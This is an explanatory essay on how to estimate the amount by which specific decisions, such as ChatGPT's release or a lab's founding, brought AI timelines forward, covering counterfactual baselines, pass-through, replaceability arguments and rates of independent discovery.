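# Estimating how much particular decisions shifted AI timelines

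## What does it mean to say a decision moved AI forward in time?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, often the level at which it could do most of the intellectual work that people do. People have long argued over those dates, and a narrower argument concerns how far particular people and companies have changed them by founding a laboratory, releasing a product or publishing a paper. Those who think advanced AI is dangerous see its earlier arrival as a harm because it leaves less time to prepare, while those who expect cures and cheap energy from it see a benefit. Both groups need to know how many months earlier it will arrive because of a given decision.

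The best-known case is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and hardly anyone doubts that it changed the industry. But estimates of how much sooner advanced AI will come because of the launch range from a few weeks to years. Some of the people making these estimates disagree about the facts, while others are answering different questions without noticing.

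The quantity at issue is a difference between two dates. Take any milestone, such as the first AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher. Its expected arrival date is the average of all the dates on which it might arrive, each weighted by its probability. Then:

shift = expected arrival date under the baseline − expected arrival date given the decision

A positive shift means that the decision brought the milestone forward, and a negative one that it pushed the milestone back. Someone who expects the milestone in March 2033 without a certain product launch, and in December 2032 with it, believes in a shift of three months. Two forecasters can be ten years apart on when the milestone will come and still agree on the shift. (Modellers often report medians instead of averages. One reason is that if there is any chance the milestone never arrives, the average date is infinitely far off.)

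### Compared with what?

One of the two dates can never be observed because it belongs to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the decision been different. A decision could have been different in countless ways, so anyone estimating the shift needs a baseline, the specific alternative to compare with the actual decision.

An invented lab shows how much hangs on this. Heron opens in 2018, publishes a new training method in 2020 and starts selling a successful product in 2022. Given all that, a forecaster expects advanced AI in January 2035. The same forecaster, with the same beliefs about how the world works, then considers three baselines (the dates are made up):

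| Baseline | What happens instead | Expected arrival | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron never opens | Its staff work for rivals, and one of the rivals finds the method in 2022 | October 2035 | 9 months |
| Heron opens a year later | Heron does the same work late, after rivals have covered part of the ground | April 2035 | 3 months |
| Heron opens on time but publishes nothing | The product still attracts money and imitators, but rivals must work out the method themselves | June 2035 | 5 months |

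A critic who says that Heron moved AI forward by nine months and a defender who says three months may differ only in which comparison they have in mind. Adding the rows together would double-count whatever publication contributed, since the nine months already include it.

Even "Heron never opens" is not quite a full description, because it leaves out what the founders would have done instead. The nine months might shrink to almost nothing if they would have stayed with their old employer and done the same research there, and could grow if they would have left the field. The baseline for ChatGPT is just as open. One could assume that OpenAI never releases a chatbot, or that it waits three and a half months and launches the chatbot together with GPT-4, the stronger model that it released in March 2023. The second baseline is a much smaller change to history, so anyone who adopts it should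 expect a much smaller shift.

### Local shift, final shift and pass-through

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that Google was working on its own chatbot and without OpenAI would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Pichai has some reason to make the gap sound small, because his company came second. Even if his estimate is right, it covers only how much sooner ChatGPT gave the world a widely used chatbot. That is a local shift, meaning a shift in a near milestone. Most people who argue about timelines care about the final shift, which is the shift in the arrival of the advanced AI they hope for or fear.

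Pass-through is the final shift divided by the local shift. If a company releases a product four months early, a pass-through of 10% means advanced AI comes 0.4 months sooner, or about twelve days. At 50% it comes two months sooner, and at 120% it comes 4.8 months sooner. So people who agree on how early the product launched can differ twelvefold on how much sooner advanced AI comes as a result.

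Pass-through can fall below 100% because advanced AI depends on many things that an early product speeds up only a little or not at all. Engineers have to design chips, and students have to become researchers. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a continually updated set of measurements from the research institute Epoch AI. If one of these is holding up progress, releasing a chatbot four months early brings advanced AI forward by much less than four months.

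A recent case, involving a delay rather than a speedup, suggests how small the fraction can be. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put such a delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later. That is a pass-through of about 5 to 7%, in large part because research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay in capabilities.

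The usual argument for a high pass-through is compounding, which is easy to get wrong. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warned that a small push early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. Readers replied that this confuses how high the curve is with when it reaches a given level. Suppose capability C grows at a constant proportional rate k, so that dC/dt = kC, and a discovery multiplies C by a factor m overnight. The new curve then stays m times higher than the old one, and the gap between them keeps widening. But a milestone that the old curve would have reached at time T now arrives at T − (ln m)/k, and every later milestone moves earlier by the same amount. That amount is exactly the time the discovery skipped, so the pass-through is 100%.

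The replies also describe a case at the other extreme, in which a button instantly completes half of all the remaining research. All research then stops for as long as that half would have taken, and afterward resumes as before. Pressing the button causes an enormous local shift but no final shift. Milder versions are plausible. A company that rushes out a product may only be making an improvement early that others would have made quickly later on.

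The figure can exceed 100% only if the early event speeds up subsequent progress more than the same event would have a few months later. Starting a process a few months early is not enough, even if the process is explosive, because the whole process then moves forward by the same few months. A launch that sets off a race between companies could qualify, if a later launch by someone more cautious would not have set off the same race. Whether it would have depends on how companies and investors would have reacted, which cannot be worked out from the arithmetic of growth.

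Some figures look like a pass-through above 100% only because they combine the effects of several delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule under which developers wait 60 days before using a new model for their own AI research. The rule delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, but that total comes from repeated waits, one for each new model. The length of the delay also depends on the final milestone. For waits of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, but three and a half to five months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

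### Compute, algorithms and scaling

Many estimates of a shift start from the resources that go into AI, such as training compute. A language model contains a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it by having it predict pieces of text and adjusting the values whenever the prediction is off. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

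That assessment lists three inputs to progress: compute, algorithms and data. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which improves performance on a wide range of tasks. People in the field call this scaling, and it has worked reliably enough for companies to invest billions in it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. If training compute were all that mattered, a decision that doubled it once and changed nothing else would move AI forward by 5.2 months.

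AI progress comes not only from more training compute but also from better algorithms and data, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers combine both kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10^26 operations with the new method counts as 2 × 10^26 with the old one.

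How fast efficiency improves is much less certain than how fast compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a twofold to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and adds that this estimate might change from day to day. The rate is hard to estimate partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and partly because much of what looks like better algorithms may be better data.

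Effective compute also does not convert directly into calendar time. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly with it, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Since 2024, developers have also made large gains by letting models work longer on each answer, which uses compute that a count of training operations does not include.

### The routes from a decision to a date

A decision made in one office can reach the rest of the field in several ways.

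The least visible contribution is the knowledge that something works. A rival who has seen a machine hold a conversation knows that building one is possible, even if the maker keeps every detail secret. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* supports publishing what models can and cannot do, arguing that this reduces the risks from powerful AI, but acknowledges the drawback that it may attract more investment or better-targeted investment.

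Publishing a technique gives rivals a method they can use as well as encouragement, but some techniques help far more than others. The Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still use, stands out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared it experimentally with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, and attributed 72% of the efficiency gains it measured to that switch (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute). A change in how developers balance model size against the amount of data made up most of the remainder, leaving little for dozens of other published improvements.

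The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale. Epoch AI notes that, in the same experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So an earlier Transformer would have helped little until someone could afford to train a big one, and extra funding would have produced less progress without the Transformer. The effects of a technique and of funding cannot be cleanly separated. These experiments were small, though, and the numbers for modern models come from extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's author considers heroic.

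When people argue that ChatGPT sped up AI, they most often point to the money it attracted. Quartz notes that Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI after the release. Only money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, or not so soon, counts towards a shift. The same goes for talent. A famous product draws students and engineers into the field, and a new lab hires them, but a researcher who moves between AI companies adds much less than one who would otherwise have stayed in physics.

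A decision can also speed up AI by putting pressure on rivals. After ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red" and Pichai reassigned several teams to speed up AI development, according to New York Times reporting relayed by City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. But a company under competitive pressure may also stop publishing its methods, and any delay this causes other researchers counts as a negative shift.

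### The first arrival and everyone else's

"The arrival of advanced AI" can mean the date when any developer first builds it or the date when a particular developer does. A decision can move one of these dates a lot and the other hardly at all.

Suppose company A would reach a milestone on 1 June and company B on 15 June. If A pauses for six weeks, its own arrival slips to the middle of July. The first arrival slips by only two weeks, because B is now first. (If B was relying on A's results to guide its own work, B slips too, and the first arrival moves further.)

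This is why a six-week delay can look both large and small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between competitors, whereas the AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days measures the effect on the wait for dangerous capabilities.

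A decision can help followers get a capability sooner without changing when the leader first reaches it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a leading lab published a method that cut this lag to four months, a given hacking ability would first appear on the same date as before, but people could run it without any company's supervision two to three months sooner. The date when it becomes openly available matters for criminal misuse, while the date when a capability first appears matters for the risk that the first superhuman system will escape its makers' control.

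## Would someone else have done it anyway?

When someone accuses a company or a researcher of bringing dangerous AI closer, the usual reply is that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that is true, the baseline looks much like what actually happened, and the shift is close to zero. Fossil-fuel companies have made the same reply in court about the fuel they sell, and Anthropic has made it about building powerful models. Spelled out, this replaceability argument has four premises:

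1. Another actor was able to do it.
2. That actor was willing to do it.
3. That actor would have done it at about the same time.
4. That actor would have done it no better, for instance no more cautiously.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the first actor made no difference.

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not quite follow. The replacement would have acted no better but might have acted worse, in which case the first actor did some good. The premises also leave out the decision's other effects, such as how investors and competitors reacted to the particular company that moved first.

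### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The best-known philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described a chemist called George. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will continue its work if George refuses, and that the job will certainly go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal.

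Williams used the case against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best results overall. He thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job, and objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what others do. He did not question the colleague's forecast, because he had written it into the story. The colleague knows that a replacement exists and will accept the job, and roughly how keen the replacement is. Nobody who founds an AI lab knows that much about what would happen if they didn't. Even if the forecast is correct, George's choice still makes a difference, because the weapons will probably arrive later if he takes the job, and that delay is a negative shift.

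Jonathan Glover examined the excuse more generally in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He remarks that a hired killer could use it too, since somebody will always take that job. Unlike Williams, Glover accepts that consequences should settle the matter, so he looks for consequences that people who use the excuse overlook. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something more useful instead. Refusing on principle may also make such work a little less respectable among colleagues. Some effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. A new AI lab could start a spiral if it convinced other labs that they had to hurry. But Glover admits that side effects will not always decide the matter, since an obscure scientist with a family to feed may change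 nothing by refusing.

Glover also distinguishes "someone else will do it" from "my share is too small to matter". In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contribution counts as its fraction of the total, not as zero. Likewise, a hundred decisions that each actually bring advanced AI forward by a day bring it forward by more than three months in total, and the small size of each contribution isn't evidence that someone else would have made it.

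### Able, willing, on time and no better

A dispute from early 2023 shows how hard the premises are to check. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. He saw the technique as a first step towards making AI safe. It also made models more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, so critics accused him of speeding up the AI development he feared. Christiano replied that the technique did not yet matter much commercially, since training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. As it became more important, he wrote, it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one would not have prevented it. Conjecture, an AI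 safety company, quoted this defence and attacked it in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*.

Christiano thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT at OpenAI, would have done the same work or something equally good. A critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and that a team at another company with no ties to Christiano would be better evidence. Two months before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a chatbot trained with human feedback. But one of the researchers behind it, Geoffrey Irving, had previously run the language-model feedback team at OpenAI. Another team's work counts as independent evidence only if the team's ability did not come from the decision in question. For the same reason, a rival that copies a published method has not shown that it could have managed without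 the paper.

*Was anyone else willing?* Companies often don't do things they could do. Conjecture argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT the few researchers at the cutting edge of machine learning felt little commercial pressure. An improvement that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. The decision itself can also make others willing. Google hurried to release a chatbot after ChatGPT alarmed its management, so we can infer little from its haste about what it would have done otherwise.

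The argument that someone else would have done it anyway most often fails on timing, because it is much easier to believe that somebody would have made an advance eventually than that they would have made it at about the same time. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then trained their models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. This is a single case, chosen by a critic of the argument. A fair test would count how often different people make the same advance independently and measure how far apart in time they make it.

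AI developers who worry about safety tend to assume that whoever replaced them would be more reckless. That may be true, but they can't observe how the replacement would have behaved, and most people think of themselves as careful. The replacement would also probably have been less skilled, since employers generally hire the best candidate they can find. Being more skilled than the next candidate is a reason to take a job in a hospital, but it is a reason to turn down a job in AI for someone who thinks faster AI progress is harmful, because they would probably speed it up more than their replacement.

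Conjecture adds that work that makes AI more capable brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find arguments for doing it faster than arguments against it. This bias doesn't make any of the premises false, but it suggests that labs and researchers will mostly err toward overestimating how replaceable they are, and that evidence from people with less at stake deserves more weight.

### No effect, an earlier date or a different actor

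People who say "it would have happened anyway" may mean that the decision had no effect, that it changed only the date, or that it changed only who did the thing and how carefully. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

In a hypothetical case, a lab called Heron published a training method in 2020 that a rival would otherwise have found in 2022. The method was inevitable, but Heron made it available two years earlier. Showing that a rival would have found the method limits the size of the local shift, but the shift is zero only if the rival would have found it on the same day.

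Christiano defends his work on training from human feedback by arguing that it made powerful AI arrive only slightly sooner, though readers have taken him to mean that it had no effect. One of them objected that if other people would have developed the technique anyway, his work must have been neutral. Christiano answered that by this reasoning, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since somebody else would have done it. In his view, the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

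Conjecture's argument about exponential curves is mistaken. Conjecture's only other reply to the idea that a slightly earlier date hardly matters is that small accelerations would quickly add up if every safety researcher reasoned like Christiano. This is Glover's bean problem, and it is a fair point about accelerations that are real but small.

The counterfactual test is harder to apply when actors are replaceable. Suppose three labs are each about to publish the same discovery in the same week. If any one of them dropped out, the discovery would still arrive on schedule, so each lab's shift is about zero and the three shifts add up to about zero, even though the discovery might arrive two years later if all three dropped out. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, doubts that asking "what if everyone did that?" can close this gap. A full description of what each lab does has to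 include that the other two are about to publish, and with that included, the question about everyone has the same answer as the question about one lab. The two-year figure uses a different baseline, in which a law or an agreement stops all three. It is useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, but it does not measure what any one lab did.

A decision can also change who develops a capability and how they handle it without changing the date. Two companies might reach the same capability in the same month, but one might test its model for dangerous behaviour first while the other releases it to anyone who wants a copy. The date of first arrival would be the same either way, but few people would say that it made no difference which company got there.

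### When rivals fill part of the gap

Replacement can be partial. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, did the most to popularise the argument and came to regret making replacement look all or nothing. Its usual example was a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to save a hundred lives, but someone else would probably have taken the post, so the true number is lower. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* applies the same reasoning to whether it is bad to become a banker, supposing that banking does harm.

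Some readers concluded that they could ignore the harm or good they did directly in a job. Benjamin Todd, one of the founders of 80,000 Hours, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), writing that the organisation had sometimes given a misleadingly simple picture in which a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The argument shows only that the true effect is smaller than the apparent one, so a job that appears to do a lot of harm would still do a lot if the true effect were half as large.

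Chains of replacements complicate this question. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a person only with whoever would have taken the same post. That second person would have left another job, which a third person might have filled, and so on. If a researcher turns down a place at one AI lab, the lab may hire somebody from another lab, which may then hire a physicist. The AI field has then lost one researcher and gained another, while physics has lost one. If nobody new enters the AI field at the end of the chain, the field is smaller.

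How much smaller depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay, as O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, argued. When a researcher leaves, pay in the field rises very slightly. That draws some people in, but it also leads employers to make do with fewer. Let e_s be the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%, and e_d the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer falls. After one departure, the field ends up smaller by

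e_d / (e_s + e_d)

of a researcher. If e_s is 2 and e_d is 3, that comes to 0.6, so newcomers replace only 40% of the person who left.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn used this model to argue that replacement is usually far from complete. He also described firms that hire everyone who is good enough. For them e_d is in effect infinite, the fraction is 1, and nobody replaces the person who leaves. Christiano, commenting on the essay, doubted that any firm's hiring bar is that rigid, because firms gradually raise the bar as more people enter a sector. In another comment, Todd estimated that one more person looking for work in a field typically adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, which implies partial replacement.

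The same reasoning applies to whole companies. Suppose a company called Heron does a fifth of the world's AI research, and the field, including Heron, is 24 months from some milestone. In the baseline, Heron closes today and its rivals immediately take over some share of its work by hiring its staff and winning its customers.

| Share of Heron's work that rivals take over | Total research (100 with Heron) | Months to the milestone | Shift from Heron staying open |
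|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | 6 months |
| 60% | 92 | 26.1 | 2.1 months |
| 90% | 98 | 24.5 | 0.5 months |
| All | 100 | 24 | 0 |

Two people can agree that rivals would take over most of Heron's work and still differ by a factor of four on the shift, if one puts the share at 60% and the other at 90%. The shift also grows from 2.1 months to 2.9 if the rivals need six months before they can take over that 60%. The table is based on the assumption that progress is proportional to the amount of research. If labs largely duplicate one another's work, losing one of them slows progress less, and every figure above zero in the last column is too high.

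### Discounting the benefits too

If someone else would have done the same work anyway, an actor may have made as little difference to its benefits as to its harms. Christiano's critic argued that if other people would have developed training from human feedback anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. The critic also recalled that some people who worked on the technique had defended it at the time by saying that it might well not happen without them.

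Actors can sometimes justify assuming that one effect of their decision would have happened anyway and another would not, but they have to give a reason. 80,000 Hours gave one when it recommended taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Someone else would probably have filled the job, but hardly anyone gives away 30% of their income, so the donations would very likely not have happened otherwise. An AI lab can similarly argue that rivals have a commercial motive to build the same product but much less motive to do the same safety research.

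Christiano argued that his team worked on human feedback before it had much commercial value, and that companies would have adopted it once it did. In his view, doing the work early therefore changed products little but let safety researchers start on the harder problems that come next. However, he conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well even on models as large as GPT-3, and began to work only on later ones. He had expected some of them to work on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had expected by waiting for someone else to develop the technique. This removes much of the benefit he claimed, without reducing the few days of acceleration.

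Labs that hope to lead by example have a harder time being consistent. A lab may say that its rivals would have built the same models at the same time whatever it did, and also that those rivals adopted stricter safety policies because it went first. Both could be true, but rivals that watch the lab closely enough to copy its policies are probably watching its product launches too, so the lab needs some evidence that the launches did not make its rivals hurry.

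## How often is the same advance made independently?

The best evidence that a rival would have made an advance at about the same time is that one did so independently. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, collected mainly from histories of science. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), the planet Neptune (Adams and Le Verrier) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application a few hours before Elisha Gray filed at the same office.

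The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, after studying 264 cases. He argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons, discoveries that only one person makes, are what need explaining. In his view, a singleton is usually a multiple that publication cut short, because rivals who read about a result stop working on it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Merton pointed to the scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton also argued that scientists would worry less about being first if they had no rivals close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

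*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". It is hard to refute because anyone can describe any singleton as an interrupted multiple. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If a hundred able people work on a problem and two succeed, the solution may look inevitable, but it could take far longer with only ten people working on it.

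In the strongest modern statement of the case, *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Lemley (2011) reviews earlier studies and case histories and concludes that two or more teams, working independently, invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. The steamboat has at least eight claimants. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors, not copiers. But a patent owner can only sue somebody who uses the invention, so these figures leave out every patented invention that nobody else made or used. Some of the case histories are also weaker evidence than they look. The Wright brothers, for example, asked the Smithsonian for all its information on flight, then added a way of controlling the aircraft. Their predecessors had supplied parts of the aeroplane but had not independently invented the whole.

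### From lists to rates

A list of advances that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out advances made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that count both. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had attempted each one.

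| What researchers counted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in a 1966 survey whom someone had already beaten on their current project | 1,947 people surveyed | 1.2% |
| Protein structures that more than one team worked out, 1999–2017 | Nearly all structures in the field | 2.9% |
| New terms that several papers brought into evolutionary medicine in the same year | 197 of 3,488 | 5.6% |
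| US patent disputes over who invented something first, 1998–2014 | 1,329, against about 6.3 million patents | 0.02% |
| Major inventions with several successes or near-successes | 72 of 190 | 38% |
| Major inventions with any other serious attempt or workable description | 105 of 190 | 55% |

Clancy doubles the survey figure to about 2.5% because the average project was presumably half finished. Clancy also thinks the 5.6% figure is too high, because one author may have written several of the papers.

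Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers. The twins resemble each other closely, and journals often printed them back to back. They are useful for comparing what happens to the same idea when different people publish it, but they do not give a reliable rate of independent discovery, because the algorithm can only detect papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full.

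The gap between 3% and 38% probably arises mostly because Potter chose inventions that changed history, while the academic studies cover ordinary research. Important problems attract more people. Among proteins, the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy concludes that almost no contributor is essential to the main advances in science and technology, but that minor advances do depend on particular people. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people are looking for them. Potter doubts that these exceptions matter much, because his list includes such ideas and the rate is still high, but he did not count them separately and calls the evidence weak.

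Many groups wanted better image recognition in 2012, but far fewer were betting on very large language models before GPT-3. Once an AI technique is famous, it is easy to forget how few people were looking for it.

### What a rate says about one discovery

Suppose many people might solve a problem, each with a small chance of success and without influencing one another. The number who succeed then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent rare events. If m is the average number of successes to expect from everyone other than the actor in question, the chance that none of them succeeds is e^(−m), and so

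chance that someone else would also have succeeded = 1 − e^(−m)

This comes to 39% when m is 0.5, 63% when m is 1, and 86% when m is 2. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) treats proofs of a theorem in this way and states the assumption that researchers work in isolation.

The psychologist Dean Simonton, who spent a decade assembling 1,434 multiples, used such models to argue that chance could explain the pattern without appeal to the spirit of the age. One can estimate m even from a list with no singletons, because in a Poisson distribution the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two is m/3. Merton's 264 cases included 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three, so m is about 0.85. Of every 1,000 possible discoveries, about 210 would be made by two or more people, 360 by only one person each, and 430 by nobody. So the model implies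 that singletons outnumber multiples, contrary to what Merton believed. Multiples make up 37% of the discoveries that are made, very close to Potter's 38%, though the match may be partly luck because the two men used different definitions. The 430 is the least reliable figure, because when Simonton simulated several versions of the process, they produced similar distributions of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

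With m at 0.85, the formula gives a 57% chance that someone else would also have succeeded. This is higher than 37% because it applies to a discoverer picked at random, and a discovery made by five people is five times as likely to be picked as one made by a single person. For a discoverer known to have come first, 37% is the better guide, because being first is some evidence that rivals were behind.

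The model underestimates how many discoveries have five or more discoverers. It predicts about two, but Merton's list has 17. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's cases, among proteins, and in a set drawn from 40 million papers. The most likely reason is that many people work on some problems and almost nobody works on others. If half of all problems have an m of 0.1 and half have an m of 1.6, the average is 0.85, but the chance of another discoverer is about 10% in the first half and 80% in the second. Anyone estimating how much a decision shifted timelines therefore has to judge which kind of problem it involved.

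Estimating how much sooner an advance arrived requires the yearly rate, r, at which rivals would have made it. If that rate is constant, the expected wait is 1/r. Suppose a lab publishes a method that its rivals would have found at a rate of 0.5 per year. Without the lab, the expected wait is two years, with a 39% chance that a rival finds the method within one year and a 92% chance within five. Clancy's calculation for ordinary papers uses the same idea. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%.

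The rate of rediscovery in AI, r, is unlikely to stay constant, because the number of researchers and the compute available to them keep growing. If r starts at 0.25, the chance of rediscovery reaches one half after 2.8 years if r stays constant, and after 1.5 years if r doubles every year.

### Why the counts can mislead

Poundstone jokes in *Poundstone's Law* that the number of independent discoverers found for a great idea is proportional to the time people spend looking for them. Historians look hardest at famous inventions, which may be part of the reason we know of more independent inventors for those than for obscure ones.

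The answer also depends heavily on what counts as the same invention. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926. He probably never built one, and could hardly have done so with the materials of the time. Bell Labs came 22 years late if a description is enough, but first if the device has to work. Potter includes such descriptions in his 105 cases but not in his 72. Multiples still occur under a strict definition. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a statistical model as rediscovered only when the later author used the same mathematics, and still finds that the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 model reappeared in 1992 and 1999.

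Discoverers who look independent may have shared information. Thomas Hancock, who patented a way of vulcanising rubber in England, apparently started work on it after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's account of the double helix as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray data. Li and colleagues also identify multiples indirectly, by grouping papers that each displaced the same earlier paper in later authors' citations. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) objects that this method can miss real multiples when one of the discoverers cites another.

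All these problems except the last tend to make multiples look too common. Publication makes them look too rare, because it stops rivals who would have succeeded a little later. Wars offer some evidence of what such rivals would have done, because they have kept researchers from reading each other's work. According to research that Clancy describes, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War, and scientists on the two sides increasingly worked on different topics. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and found nobody in America who could help. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

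These cases suggest that, for many discoveries, nobody else is on the way to making the same one. But they are an imperfect guide to what happens when one AI lab drops out of a field in which everybody else still reads the same papers. Isolated researchers miss the publications that would lead them to stop working on a problem someone else has solved, but they also lack the shared knowledge that leads people to the same discoveries.

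### Three cases from AI

Backpropagation is the classic example in AI of an advance that several people made independently. It calculates how much each adjustable value in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct all the values at once. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in a Finnish thesis in 1970 but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in a Harvard thesis in 1974 and later proposed using it to train neural networks. In 1985 David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each described a version. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that made the method popular.

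These discoveries were largely independent. The people involved worked in different fields and countries, and mainly had in common the chain rule of calculus, which is centuries old. Others knew the method before the 1986 paper, but the paper may well have led most researchers to start using it sooner, since Werbos's thesis had attracted little attention for over a decade. Merton thought multiples are useful because a discovery can be published and ignored, and each repetition gives it another chance of being noticed.

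Two teams independently published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a short code and generate new examples from those codes, within four weeks of each other. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London posted essentially the same method on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling acknowledge in their paper that the other work was independent, and 27 days would have been very little time to copy it. Both teams drew on the same recent research, but without one of the teams, the method would still have appeared within a few weeks of when it did.

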